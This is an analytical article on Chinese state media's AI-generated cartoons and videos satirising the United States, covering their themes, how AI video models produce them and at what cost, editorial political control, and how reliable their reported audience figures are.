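The next clip, 环球网's *10秒漫话世界｜搭得越高，摔得越惨* (2026), came out on 13 August. Its title means "the higher you build, the harder you fall". The caption lists military, economic, technological and digital hegemony as tools in an American toolbox and condemns the "small yard, high fence", American officials' phrase for strict controls on a few important technologies. The credits for both clips name a studio called "AI看环球" ("AI Looks at the Globe") but do not state that a model generated the pictures.

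Huanqiu's captions read like an old-fashioned editorial, with some of the stiffest language in Chinese politics, though the clips last about as long as an advertisement. AP was still right that state media had found a livelier way to address the public. Xinhua's English captions are far more casual. In its cartoon of 12 October, "Rules for thee, not for me", the United States tells other countries, "Don't buy Russian fuel, or face the consequences!" and then decides, with a clown emoji, "I'll get some anyway". Xinhua gave no details of the American purchase, so readers could not check the claim from the cartoon. China also had its own interest in the issue, because it was one of the largest buyers of Russian oil and the United States was pressing it to stop.

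The 24 October cartoon about nuclear weapons uses the same formula. In it, America asks other countries to denuclearise, then practises with its own nuclear forces. Xinhua named a real exercise, Global Thunder 27, but the US military holds a Global Thunder exercise almost every year. The charge of hypocrisy would also fit China, which opposes the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries but has been enlarging its own arsenal for years.

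### Did meetings between Trump and Xi make a difference?

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed on a one-year trade truce. Less than three months later, a Xinhua video showed Trump with a baseball bat. The 2025 videos were about a trade dispute with China, while those of early 2026 were mostly about Greenland, Latin America and Iran. The truce may have contributed to this change, but Trump's actions in those places explain it just as well, and "I Don't Care" still included a complaint about tariffs.

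A later meeting gives a slightly better test. In November 2026 Trump travelled to China for a summit with Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, according to *Saturday Bonus Cartoons* (Counterpoint, 2026), from a satirical American newsletter. Xinhua published both of its October cartoons in the six weeks before the newsletter came out, so it had not stopped ridiculing Washington as the summit approached. Neither caption names Trump, which could be tact towards a guest, but the June caption did not name him either. Xinhua may still have paused in the last weeks before the summit, since the latest cartoon among these examples is dated 24 October.

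### How much of the output is about America?

The known examples are a poor guide to how much state media publish. Foreign journalists write about the videos that go viral or concern their own readers, which favours English-language jokes about Trump. People find Xinhua's small cartoons mainly because the agency puts "AI" in their titles. Clips that stay on Douyin or WeChat, or that nobody shares, are much easier to miss. Without a full count, nobody can tell whether Xinhua makes more AI videos about the United States than it did a year ago, or what share of its AI videos they make up.

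Chinese AI videos target other countries too. After Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke in November 2025 about a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan, China Daily's AI studio made a video about the "ghost" of Japanese militarism. In December the Chinese military's Eastern Theater Command released an animation of shark-like torpedoes, bee-like drones and android soldiers on their way to stop Taiwanese independence. In June 2026 a cartoon under Xinhua's "AI Cartoon" label mocked Japan and the Philippines as conspirators over their talks on a maritime boundary. The website Shanghai Sun reposted it (Shanghai Sun's *AI Cartoon*). China Daily's July animation, which led to the Philippine protest, is another example.

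Chinese outlets can also make the United States look weak without cartoons. DW reported that the Chinese military's official Douyin account used detailed satellite images to analyse American deployments in the Gulf during the Iran war. Viewers in China could have seen that video in the same month as CCTV's animated cats.

### From accusation to fable

The best-documented videos, listed here with the Iran film for comparison, nevertheless differ in ways that matter for how people might judge them.

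| Date | Outlet and video | Language and form | Who stands for America | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | CGTN, "A Fractured America" | English, narrated series | Ordinary Americans | Inequality and the arms industry |
| About April 2024 | Xinhua, song about debt | English, music video | Uncle Sam | The national debt |
| April 2025 | CGTN, "Look What You Taxed Us Through" | English with Chinese lyrics, song | Trump and a struggling consumer | The cost of tariffs to Americans |
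| April 2025 | Xinhua, "T.A.R.I.F.F." | English, science fiction | An official and her robot | Tariffs, at home and abroad |
| January 2026 | Xinhua, reply to the penguin picture | English caption, visual joke | Trump dressed as Uncle Sam | The threat to Greenland |
| January 2026 | China Daily, "I Don't Care" | English, song | Uncle Sam | Greenland, tariffs and Iran |
| February 2026 | Xinhua, song about Greenland | English, music video | An eagle in uniform | The threat to Greenland |
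| March 2026 | Xinhua, caged birds | English, fable | An eagle in a suit | American power in the Americas |
| March 2026 | CCTV, Iran film | Mandarin, martial-arts fable | An eagle in a crown | The Iran war and the dollar |
| June 2026 | Xinhua, "Uncle Sam's family dinner" | English, captioned cartoon | Uncle Sam, in the title | The cost of the war to Americans |
| August 2026 | Huanqiu, ten-second clips | Chinese, captioned cartoons | "The United States", in the captions | Policy on AI |
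| October 2026 | Xinhua, two "thee" and "me" cartoons | English, captioned cartoons | "U.S.", in mock dialogue | Double standards on fuel and nuclear weapons |

"A Fractured America" resembles a short documentary. Its narrator makes general claims about how the country works, which a sceptical viewer can look up, and a single wrong number can discredit a claim. The tariff song keeps part of that approach by naming sources at the end. The eagle videos have no sources and hardly need them, because they rely on a comparison instead of claims that can be checked. The weak point of a comparison is usually something it leaves out, such as the negotiations over Greenland, but it can still feel true to a viewer who already distrusts Washington.

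The choice of character affects who gets the blame. A video that shows Trump attacks one man's decisions, and an American who voted against him can enjoy it. An eagle or Uncle Sam represents the country under any president, so greed and bullying look like permanent features of the United States. Xinhua's penguin video does both by dressing Trump as Uncle Sam. Xinhua showed Trump in January, so state media were clearly free to do so and chose to use eagles in February and March. They may have done this for diplomatic reasons, or because an eagle among smaller birds was a good image of a powerful country and its neighbours.

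The victims also changed. In 2024 and 2025 they were mostly American workers and shoppers, and CGTN spoke to them in their own language about their bills. In early 2026 they were a penguin, some small birds and a clan of cats, all standing for foreigners. The switch followed the news, and it also suits a worldwide audience better, because someone in Brazil or Indonesia has more reason to care about how Washington treats weaker countries than about American grocery prices. Xinhua still used the older theme in "Uncle Sam's family dinner", where it asked Americans what the Iran war, the largest foreign story of the year, was costing them.

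## How are the videos made, and who controls their message?

Chinese state media publish very little about how they make these videos. Xinhua's *AIGC Video* (2026), a July clip about a war that comes back like a boomerang, credits only "Xinhua Global Service" and an editor called "huaxia", an old name for China. "AIGC" stands for AI-generated content. The agency's June cartoon about the cost of the Iran war has the same credits. CCTV does not appear to have publicly explained how it made its Iran film, and AP's report, as carried by The Star, names no software, staff or budget, so any claim about which model generated the eagle in the film is a guess.

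Commercial studios are more open about how they work. The most useful account is *没有摄像、没有演员,一部AI生成短剧是如何诞生的?* (2026) by Voice of China, China Media Group's news radio channel and a sister organisation of CCTV. Its reporters followed a 20-person team making a 60-episode AI drama without cameras or actors. CCTV's staff may have worked differently, but anyone who builds a story from short generated clips faces most of the same tasks.

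### From script to finished film

The process starts with a script, which people usually write. Zheng Jieyi, who runs the team, told the reporters that AI does not write the scripts for AI dramas. Studios adapt popular novels, share scripts with each other or write new ones. A director and a producer then break the story into characters, relationships, settings and conflicts. In a political allegory, the writers settle much of the message at this stage by deciding who attacks first and who never appears.

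Next, the team feeds the script to a language model, which writes descriptions of the characters, places and props. An image model turns these into pictures. The team gives the best ones to the video model as reference images for what a character should look like. For CCTV's eagle, the reference images might show the crown, the robe and the head from several angles. Wan2.7-Image, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, can take nine reference images and return 12 new pictures in a single request, according to Manila Bulletin (2026).

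The team then makes a storyboard or shot list, which sets out the action, framing and camera movement for each shot. Zheng Jieyi's team gets from a finished script to a storyboard in a day or two, compared with a week or more in conventional production. Each storyboard entry becomes a prompt, the written instruction for the video model. Prompts can be very short. In *AI“拍”历史剧，如何不失“魂”*, Wang Di (2026) described a class in Chongqing where a studio representative suggested typing "Huo Qubing, Hexi, heavy snow", adding "telephoto, beacon fire" and leaving the rest to the model. Huo Qubing was a general who lived more than 2,000 years ago, and the students wanted to know how to check the generated armour against the historical record.

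Generating the clips is the slowest and most expensive part of the work, according to Voice of China. Chinese creators call it *chouka* (抽卡), "drawing cards", after mobile games in which players pay for a random card and hope for a rare one. The same prompt gives a different result each time, so a team generates many versions and throws most of them away. Zheng Dongzhe, who made a sample of just over three minutes with three or four colleagues, went through about a hundred or more clips.

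Some models now produce speech, sound effects and music along with the picture, but the team still refines the sound and editing by hand. Editors compare every 15-second clip with the ones before and after it to catch unintended changes in faces, costumes or rooms.

Subtitles and dubbing usually come last. A laboratory in Hunan province has built a system that translates into more than 20 languages and imitates the original actors' voices. Its director told People's Daily (2026) that a two-hour drama now takes a few hours to translate, down from one or two weeks. CCTV should have been able to add English subtitles easily, but a user of X supplied the ones that made the Iran film known abroad.

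A commercial drama also has to pass reviews by the platform that will show it, which asks for script changes, including removing violent or suggestive material, and later checks the sample and the finished episodes. Since April 2026, the National Radio and Television Administration has required makers of AI short dramas to file them with the authorities before release. A state outlet publishes its own work, so it can handle political approval internally, where outsiders cannot see which jokes an editor cut.

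### How a model turns noise into frames

Most leading video models use a method called diffusion, though developers seldom publish every detail of a commercial model. During training, the developer adds random visual noise, like the static on an old television, to a huge number of captioned video clips. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in each clip, using the caption as a guide. The noise ranges from faint to strong enough to hide the clip completely, so the network learns to handle every level.

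To make a new clip, the software starts with pure noise and a prompt. At each step, the network uses the prompt to estimate the noise, and the software removes a little of it. This repeats, often dozens of times. Rough shapes and movements tend to appear first, such as a large pale bird in front of a canyon, followed by details such as the feathers and the texture of the rock. To save computing power, the model usually works on a compressed version of the video, which a decoder then turns into full-size frames.

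A typical system generates all the frames of a clip together, so a wing rises smoothly and the eagle keeps the same crown from one second to the next. But the next clip starts from new noise, without any information from the previous one. "A white eagle in a crown and robe" could describe many different birds, so without more guidance the second eagle may have a longer beak or a different crown.

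Reference images narrow the model's choices but cannot eliminate them. A picture of the eagle's face does not show the back of his robe, so the model has to generate whatever the picture leaves out. Scenes with several characters are harder still. ByteDance's technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (Team Seedance, 2026), lists consistency among several subjects as a weakness and notes that characters sometimes went missing or appeared twice when the model continued an existing video.

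### What Seedance and Wan can do

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds with sound, and a single clip can contain several shots. On 8 April, it ranked first for making videos from text on Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous results. It scored 1450 and a version of Google's Veo 3.1 scored 1371, a gap that implies Seedance would win about 61% of direct comparisons between the two.

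ByteDance's own tests help explain why studios still discard so much footage. When the model worked from text alone, 97.6% of its clips scored at least three out of five for motion, which the company counts as usable. Only 67.2% scored four or more for motion, and 51.2% did so for following the prompt. An editor needs a clip that is good in every respect and matches the clips around it, so the share worth keeping is smaller than any of these figures.

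Animal allegories are especially hard to generate. Seedance 2.0 averaged 3.43 for following prompts but only 2.86 in the "anthropomorphic motion" category, which presumably covers animals and objects that move like people. Groups moving together were difficult for every model Team Seedance tested. A scene of a robed eagle commanding an army involves both difficulties. Seedance 2.0 is better at fight scenes. For combat effects that started from a still image, it scored 3.63 for motion, while Kling 3.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, scored 2.25.

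Alibaba's Wan2.7-Video offers similar functions. Alibaba Cloud described it as a set of four models, which work from text, a starting image, reference material or an existing video to be edited. Clips last 2 to 15 seconds at 720p or 1080p, according to SVG Europe, a trade publication. But Artlist's *Wan 2.7*, a help page from a company that sells access to the model, gives a limit of 10 seconds for clips based on references. A film with recurring characters would therefore need more clips than it would if each could last 15 seconds. People's Daily praised Wan2.7 for reproducing martial-arts movements and keeping track of up to five characters in a scene. However, the newspaper overstated the standard resolution of Seedance 2.0, giving it as 1080p when ByteDance's report gives 480p and 720p.

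The newest models address the consistency problem by making longer clips. Seedance 2.5, released on 31 July, generates up to 30 seconds at a time, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Users can then extend the video repeatedly, and the model uses the earlier footage as a guide to characters and setting. They can also edit a few chosen seconds to fix a flaw without discarding the whole clip. In July Alibaba's Wan team released Wan-Dancer, which makes dance videos about a minute long from a piece of music, according to *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals*, a post on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face.

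| Model | Longest single clip | Reference material it accepts | Fewest clips for five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 15 seconds | 9 images, 3 videos, 3 audio clips | 20 |
| Wan2.7-Video | 15 seconds, or 10 with references | Images and videos | 20, or 30 with references |
| Seedance 2.5 | 30 seconds | 30 images, 10 videos, 10 audio clips | 10 |

ByteDance may release Seedance 3.0 in late December. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) traces that date to a social media post by the filmmaker Junie Lau. ByteDance has not announced a date or described what the model will do.

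### What five minutes might cost

A five-minute film needs at least 20 usable clips of 15 seconds each. ByteDance charges for Seedance 2.0 by the token, a unit of computing work that grows with the length and size of the video. CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026) gives a price of 46 yuan per million tokens and about 308,880 tokens for 15 seconds, so one clip costs about 14.2 yuan, or $2.06 at the article's exchange rate.

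The total cost depends mostly on the share of clips the maker discards. If that share is *d*, the cost in yuan is 20 × 14.2 ÷ (1 − *d*). Twelve full-length clips would fill Zheng Dongzhe's three-minute sample, so if he generated about a hundred, he discarded roughly 88%. The cat-video creator whom Xinhua interviewed used to need about ten attempts per segment, which means discarding about 90%.

| Share discarded | Clips generated | Cost in yuan | Cost in dollars |
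|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 284 | 41 |
| 50% | 40 | 568 | 82 |
| 88% | 167 | 2,373 | 344 |
| 90% | 200 | 2,842 | 412 |

These totals assume that every attempt runs for 15 seconds. Makers can save money by testing ideas in shorter clips, or spend more by using only the best few seconds of each clip. Actual budgets vary just as widely. One user made a two-minute science-fiction film with Seedance 2.0 for 330.6 yuan, according to Asia Society's weekly briefing, *China 5*. Five minutes at that rate would cost about 830 yuan. Voice of China put the computing cost at several hundred yuan for an average-quality minute and 1,000 yuan or more for a top-quality one. Computing for a top-quality five-minute film would therefore cost at least 5,000 yuan, or about $725.

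Prices abroad are higher. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists a reseller's price of $0.30 per second for Seedance 2.0, or $90 for five minutes if no clips are discarded. The newer model costs only somewhat less. *Seedance 2.5*, a price list from another reseller, Pika, gives a rate of $11.235 per million tokens for 720p video, or about $73 for five minutes at 24 frames per second. Discarding fewer clips would save more than switching models.

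None of these estimates is CCTV's budget. In early March, two weeks before the Iran film came out, only ByteDance's staff and some invited companies could use Seedance 2.0's business interface, although the public could use the model through ByteDance's apps. The estimates also leave out wages. Paying a few writers, designers and editors for two weeks would cost far more than generating 200 clips, so staff are probably still a broadcaster's main expense.

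People's Daily reported that a minute of high-quality visual effects often takes dozens of people several weeks by conventional methods, while one person using AI can finish several minutes of film in a day. The newspaper named no production for either figure, and it was comparing AI with expensive cinema effects rather than with simple cartoons of Uncle Sam, which never needed dozens of people. Zheng Jieyi's team has 20 people, which suggests that careful AI work takes more labour than one person can do in a day, even though AI now handles about 70% of the production process by the producer's estimate.

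The savings matter most to an outlet that wants to publish often, as Lindsay Gorman argued about CGTN's 2024 series. Because the clips are cheap to make, Xinhua also loses little money when nobody shares a ten-second joke, and it can try another the next week.

### The newsroom studios

China Media Group was making AI animation long before the Iran film. In February 2024 CCTV began showing *Qianqiu Shisong*, a 26-episode cartoon series based on classical Chinese poems. TechNode reported that the group's own model, CMG Media GPT, and technology from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory supported art design, video generation and post-production. In an article on the series, Ma Jiaojiao and Li Benqian wrote that AI helped create palaces, courtyards and Tang dynasty costumes. For an episode about the poet Meng Haoran, the makers based his tea set on objects from the period.

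CCTV's Iran film has a very different purpose, but it also uses robes, old buildings and an invented Chinese past, so the broadcaster already had two years to practise the style. It may have used the same tools again or switched to a newer outside model.

China Daily's AI Inspiration Studio made a November 2025 video about Japanese militarism that combined an animated political cartoon with AI-generated imagery, a format the newspaper calls "current-affairs cartoon plus AI creativity". David Bandurski, the director of China Media Project, concluded from this and later videos that the studio's aim appears to be to respond quickly to whatever is in the news. In 2024, China Daily also hired Tencent Cloud to build a system of AI agents for automating news production and content review, which could help staff produce material faster and check it before publication.

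Qu Yingpu, China Daily's president and editor-in-chief, explained the larger plan in *Qiushi*, the Party's main journal of theory. Qu wrote that AI was changing from a "cognitive tool" that helps state media understand foreign audiences into an "action tool" that can reach them. He called for merging the newspaper, website and social media accounts into one production system, using AI throughout it, and building partnerships with ministries, think tanks and universities abroad. The newspaper already leads a network of more than 90 media organisations in South and Southeast Asia, which could help distribute what the studio makes.

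"I Don't Care", China Daily's Greenland song, is the clearest example of the speed Qu wants, since it came out on the same day as the White House's penguin picture. Zheng Jieyi's team would need longer than that just to prepare a storyboard, so China Daily either used a much simpler process or had a head start. Satire can also be made quickly without AI. Full episodes of the American satire *South Park* have been produced in about six days with ordinary computer animation, and a newspaper cartoonist can draw a still picture in an afternoon. AI lets a newsroom produce a moving picture with a song almost as quickly as the cartoonist works.

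CCTV took longer over the Iran film, which came out 18 days after the first strikes. That left time for a proper script, several rounds of clips and review by senior editors. Eighteen days is still fast for five minutes of detailed animation about a war that was still going on.

### Political control and the limits of satire

Qu said media organisations may use a new technology only once it is "safe, reliable, and controllable", and only while "maintaining a strict hold on the political direction". Bandurski argued that such demands have always held back creativity in Chinese media, and that everyone in the AI Inspiration Studio will be asking themselves, "Is this OK?" Writers who have to ask that about every line will tend to choose jokes similar to ones their superiors have already approved.

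Bandurski's main evidence is the poor response to the Chinese military's animation about Taiwan, which some viewers dismissed as "AI slop". But one weak video doesn't show that political control was the cause, and CCTV's Iran film won over many Chinese viewers under the same system. Control may do less damage when the target is Washington, because the writers have plenty of safe material and the government has already taken a side. Even then, a joke about China's own interest in Gulf oil would be much riskier than one portraying the eagle as greedy, vain or stupid.

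Several Chinese rules protect the state and its heroes from ridicule, but none of them gives American leaders comparable protection. The 2023 rules for public generative AI services prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state, damages the country's image or promotes ethnic hatred and discrimination. A 2018 law protects the reputation of "heroes and martyrs", and since 2021 courts have been able to imprison people for up to three years for insulting them. In 2023 the authorities in Beijing took about 14.7 million yuan (roughly $2 million) in fines and confiscated income from a comedy company after one of its performers used a slogan that Xi had given the army in a joke about stray dogs.

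Even under political control, a video can follow Beijing's position on a territorial dispute exactly and still insult the people it's supposed to influence. The July 2026 animation that led to the Philippine protest showed Filipinos as monkeys, and Manila called this deeply offensive, according to SINDOnews' *Media China Gambarkan Orang Filipina sebagai Monyet, Manila Marah* (2026). Editors who mainly look for political mistakes may overlook such an insult, or may not see it as a problem.

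Technical restrictions can also affect the choice of characters. Asia Society reported that ByteDance suspended uploads of real faces to Seedance 2.0 soon after its launch, when the model reproduced a person's voice from only a photograph. That restriction could prevent users from animating a realistic Trump but not an eagle, so state media may have had another reason to prefer animals from February onwards. However, nobody has shown that they used Seedance or that the restriction applied to them.

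Ordinary Chinese users often work with the same material as state media. Chen reported that CCTV's film inspired many user-made sequels. Official accounts also borrow from users. People's Daily reported that in April 2026 users made many variations on an AI martial-arts short about a swordsman who uses a braised duck to save a fox on a snowy mountain. The duck later returns in human form and explains that it is not the fox. Police in Taizhou used the joke in a fraud warning, and provincial tourism offices used it to advertise their scenery. The joke had no political target, so official accounts could safely join in.

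Other jokes are riskier because they mock the United States in the language of Chinese politics. Yew (2026), in *When China laughs at the US' AI boom*, collected several that circulated around the American midterm elections in November. One was a fake AP report in which the Democrats told officials to "thoroughly study and grasp the important spirit" of their party's platform. It said that data centres were for computing, not speculation, a play on Xi's famous line that houses are for living in. In the report, the Democrats also imposed "three red lines" on borrowing by AI companies, as Beijing had done to property developers.

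Another parody, in the style of a Mao-era propaganda poster, blamed the "Great AI Bubble" on Trump and a "Gang of Four" made up of American technology leaders. The original Gang of Four, which included Mao's wife, helped lead the Cultural Revolution. The commentator Cui Mao compared America's AI boom to the Great Leap Forward, the 1958 campaign whose impossible production targets contributed to a devastating famine. He changed one of the campaign's best-known farming slogans to "The bolder the people, the greater the GPU output". GPUs are the chips that developers use to train AI models.

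These jokes are aimed at Washington, but they only work if the reader remembers a Chinese slogan or disaster. Huanqiu's August clips also attacked American AI policy, but their captions used official language seriously. The fake AP report spread on WeChat, so there is some room for this kind of humour inside China. But Cui Mao posted on X, which China blocks, and the newspaper's copy of the poster came from Facebook. A Xinhua editor who published the Great Leap Forward joke would have to answer to the Party for a cartoon about America that reminded readers of the famine.

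## How many people watch them?

Only the platforms know how many people have watched CCTV's Iran film or any of the other videos, and they have not published the figures. Outsiders have to rely on likes, view counts and follower numbers, which measure different things. The outlets also publish their own audience claims, which are hard to check independently.

### The Iran film at home and abroad

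In China the film drew nearly a million likes within hours, according to Zheng, who did not name the platform. Other Chinese videos have drawn far more. The Chinese military's satellite-image analysis of American deployments received over 6 million likes on Douyin. One episode of "ENEMY", a short drama that amateurs made without AI, received more than 11.7 million there, according to *Handmade*, an article in the Shanghai-based online magazine Sixth Tone. The figure for CCTV's film covers only the first hours, so the eventual gap may be smaller.

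The user-made sequels that Chen reported can bring the eagle and the cats to people who never saw the original, and CCTV's count does not include their views. But CCTV released its film during a craze for remixing AI martial-arts shorts. The story about the fox and the braised duck began as an advertisement by four employees of a Guiyang company that sells the duck. They finished the first episode in five hours, in the style of Shaw Brothers, a Hong Kong studio famous for martial-arts films. By late March the series had 5 billion plays, according to *刷屏50亿的“雪山救狐”主创竟在贵阳卖酱板鸭* (2026), an article in the local evening newspaper, 贵阳晚报. The *People's Daily*, the national anti-fraud centre and an air force account had made their own versions. Some people may therefore have made sequels to CCTV's film more because remixes were in fashion than because they were interested in Iran.

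The best-known figure for viewing abroad comes from AP, which reported in The Star that the subtitled copy on X drew more than a million views in a few days. That copy was a private repost, so the figure doesn't show how well CCTV reaches foreigners through its own accounts. It doesn't measure the American audience either, since people in India, Nigeria or the Chinese diaspora can also read English subtitles. It also leaves out people who saw the film on other sites or learned about it from the news.

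Clips posted on platforms blocked in China can also find viewers there. 无心简影 shared Xinhua's Facebook video for the American anniversary with readers in China, in a post tagged for curiosities from overseas. A clip's foreign origin may even add to its appeal.

### The account matrix

The "matrix" that AP described is also a Chinese media term, *juzhen* (矩阵), for a set of accounts that an organisation runs side by side. In its social responsibility report for 2025, China Daily claims more than 110 million followers on Facebook, 4.15 million on X and 1.58 million on Instagram. The newspaper also runs science and technology accounts for foreigners, such as SciHubChina and Megaproject, and says they have about 10 million followers. Provinces have their own brands, such as Guangdong's "Daily Bae", which has 1.1 million followers on Facebook, according to China Media Project.

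Diplomats and sympathetic foreigners extend state media's network. In *The Role of "State Endorsers" in Extending Chinese Propaganda*, Brockling, Hu and Fu studied foreign YouTubers living in China who have no open tie to the state but nearly always agree with it in their videos. Chinese officials promoted these YouTubers on Twitter (now X). The researchers compared the YouTubers with state media, using 153,932 videos and 5.41 million comments and replies, and found evidence that the YouTubers extend the reach of China's public diplomacy.

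Fake accounts can also add to the numbers. An investigation by AP and the Oxford Internet Institute found that such accounts amplified posts by Chinese diplomats and state outlets, according to Winkleman in *The Graphic Truth*. Bots can also bury posts. In early 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, alleged that Beijing controlled 5 to 10 million accounts and used them to flood Chinese-language searches with pornographic ads during political unrest, according to The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* (2026). AP did not link bots to any particular cartoon.

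### How a clip gets beyond its followers

A clip from an account with few followers can reach a huge audience, because recommendation systems choose much of what people see. The platform first shows a new clip to a limited number of users, some of whom may follow the account. Its software records whether they finish the clip, replay it, share it, comment or swipe away. It uses these reactions and each user's past behaviour to predict who else is likely to watch. A clip that does well goes to a larger group, and the process repeats. TikTok and Douyin depend heavily on this method, while Facebook and X mix recommendations with posts from accounts the user follows.

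A repost shows the clip to another account's followers and gives the software new data on viewers' reactions. People who share an eagle cartoon to criticize it as Chinese propaganda also spread it.

Small differences in appeal can make a large difference to a video's total audience. Suppose a clip starts with 10,000 viewers, and each viewer leads to *r* more on average, through a share or a recommendation. If *r* is below 1, the total audience is 10,000 ÷ (1 − *r*). That gives 20,000 viewers if *r* is 0.5, 100,000 if it is 0.9 and a million if it is 0.99. Real audiences don't follow this formula exactly, but it helps explain why one video can reach fifty times as many people as another from the same outlet.

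### What counts as a view

Each platform sets its own rule for counting views, and most of the rules are generous.

| Where | What the public number records |
|---|---|
| X, for a post | Each time the post appears on a user's screen |
| X, for a video | At least two seconds of play with half the player in sight |
| TikTok | Each time the video starts to play |
| YouTube Shorts | Each time the clip starts or restarts, under a rule from March 2025 |
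| Facebook and Instagram | Each time the video starts to play, including replays |
| Douyin | Likes, comments and shares, because ordinary users do not see a play count |

YouTube applies a stricter test to longer videos but does not publish the details.

AP did not specify whether its million views were for the post or for the video. Even a video view can mean only two seconds of watching, which is less than 1% of a five-minute film. A million views would add up to about 560 hours of watching if everyone stopped after two seconds, and about 83,000 hours if everyone finished. AP's number is not enough to work out where between the two the true figure lies.

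These counts don't show how many people watched, since one person can watch several times. The fox series' 5 billion plays come to about 3.5 for every person in China.

### Seventy million and twenty thousand

In its own Chinese text, China Daily claims a 传播量 (*chuanboliang*, roughly "volume of spread") of more than 70 million for a series of short commentaries, and names its AI video about the "ghost" of Japanese militarism as the example. China Media Project reported the claim as more than 70 million views for that video, which would make it one of the biggest successes. China Daily doesn't define 传播量, but the same document uses separate words for reads and for coverage, so "spread" may combine several kinds of contact, perhaps including copies on other sites.

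China Daily's figure of 70 million for the Japan series is smaller than the nearly 200 million it claims for a documentary series about Taiwan and the 1.2 billion it claims for a film about ancient Egypt. The Egyptian figure is more than two and a half times the 470 million users the newspaper claims across all its media, so it must count some people more than once or include people outside that user base. If China Daily calculated the Japan figure the same way, far fewer than 70 million people may have seen the series.

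The newspaper has reasons to prefer a generous measure of its audience. Every Chinese media outlet has to publish one of these annual reports, and China Daily lists the series under its political responsibilities. *Digital Hope or Digital Trap?*, an article in the *Made in China Journal*, describes how Chinese media increasingly emphasize their performance on foreign platforms. China Daily concedes that its system for evaluating output across different media needs more work.

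The Chinese military's animation about Taiwan looks like the opposite case. After its release in December 2025, state outlets shared it widely on foreign platforms. China Media Project checked the copies that Global Times and CCTV posted on Facebook and CGTN posted on YouTube. The three accounts had 133 million followers and subscribers in total, but their copies had fewer than 20,000 likes between them:

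20,000 ÷ 133,000,000 ≈ 0.00015, or about 0.015%

The Taiwan animation's 20,000 likes amount to one for every 6,650 followers. That is a very weak response, but it doesn't show how many people watched, because most viewers never press "like". The braised-duck short had three or four thousand likes and several hundred thousand plays on its first morning, according to 贵阳晚报. That is around one like per 100 plays. At the same rate, the Taiwan animation would have had about 2 million views. At 5% it would have had 400,000, and at 0.2% it would have had 10 million.

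The total of 133 million followers is just as hard to interpret. Someone who follows all three accounts is counted three times, many followers may no longer use the platform, and recommendation systems may not have shown the video to most of the rest. Some of the likes may also have come from people who follow none of the accounts.

The figure for the Japan series is 3,500 times the figure for the Taiwan animation, or 35 times with the 1% assumption. A full count would narrow the gap further, because the Japan figure covers several videos and appears to include every platform, while the Taiwan figure covers one video on three foreign accounts. The Japan series may still have been more popular, but the figures are not comparable enough to tell.

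### Followers, advertising and comments

Chinese state accounts have long received little engagement for the number of followers they have. The Brussels research group EU DisinfoLab (2020) found that French-language accounts had extremely few video views for their size and suspected that some of the activity around them was inauthentic. Two years later, CGTN had nearly 5 million more Twitter followers than America's CBS News but received less than a quarter as many likes and retweets per post, according to The Diplomat's *Despite High Ambition, China's Media Influence Operation Is Far From Successful* (2022).

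*China's international media on social media*, a more recent report by the Berlin research organisation CeMAS, covers twelve German-language outlets and video bloggers in February 2026. Their Facebook pages had 140 million followers, an average of almost 12 million each, though Germany has only about 84 million people. The four active X accounts had just over 30,000 followers in total, and two Instagram profiles had about 6,000. The researchers doubted that all the Facebook followers were genuine, because the posts drew so little engagement.

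Fake followers are one possible explanation. Others are that people followed a page years ago after seeing an advertisement and then lost interest, or that Facebook rarely shows them its posts. In any of these cases, the number of followers is a poor guide to how many people watch a new cartoon.

Advertising can raise both views and follower numbers. China Media Project examined "China Says", an account that an organisation under the State Council Information Office runs without publicising the connection. The account bought 109 advertisements on X in less than a year and ran some for more than six months. A private marketing firm took over the campaign in July and widened the target audience from people interested in China to every country. Eight similar accounts had bought no advertisements. *CGTN and its influencer studios*, a newsletter article, describes the same tactic on Facebook,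 where paid promotion boosted followers and views for pages in the names of CGTN presenters. Neither source connects these purchases with the animations about America, but readers cannot tell from a view count alone which views an outlet paid for.

Comments also need to be read with caution. AP reported rave reviews of the Iran film in China, but Chinese platforms remove political criticism and account owners can often choose which replies to display, so viewers who thought the film was too kind to Iran's government had little reason to say so. Under CGTN's copy of the Taiwan animation, YouTube users complained, and one wrote that "old men who don't have a clue" had made it. YouTube also lets channel owners hide comments, but CGTN had evidently left some of the complaints up. The difference in reception therefore partly reflects how freely viewers could comment.

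### What independent researchers have measured

The Iran film and the Taiwan animation are unusual cases. Journalists wrote about the film because it had gone viral, and China Media Project used the animation to show how hard successful messaging can be. *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) is a better guide to ordinary results. The researchers collected TikTok videos about China in February 2025. They searched for "#China" from ten new accounts in American cities, so that their own viewing habits wouldn't affect the results, then traced more accounts through the followers of the accounts they found.

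The data include 316 videos from 24 state media accounts and 3,321 from 204 influencers who portrayed China positively. About 5% of the state media videos (roughly 16) had reached 2.5 million views, compared with about 10% of the influencers' videos (roughly 330). A million views for a subtitled cartoon is therefore good but not extraordinary for content about China, although TikTok and X count views differently. Even the influencers' videos appeared rarely in users' feeds compared with non-political videos.

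The researchers also built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Most could skip videos freely. On average, they watched 27% of each state media video, 28% of each pro-China influencer video and 20% of each entertainment video from popular accounts. Nature clips had the highest average, at 34%. Unusually fast swiping therefore probably doesn't explain state media's smaller audience on the real TikTok. However, the setting was artificial because participants had to stay for the full four minutes and knew they might see material from the Chinese government.

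Age made a larger difference. People under 30 watched 18% of the average state media video, while older people watched 32%. This fits poorly with Shi Anbin's prediction that AI "infotainment" will work better on the young, but does not refute it, because the experiment did not test AI cartoons separately and younger users also skipped the influencers' videos sooner.

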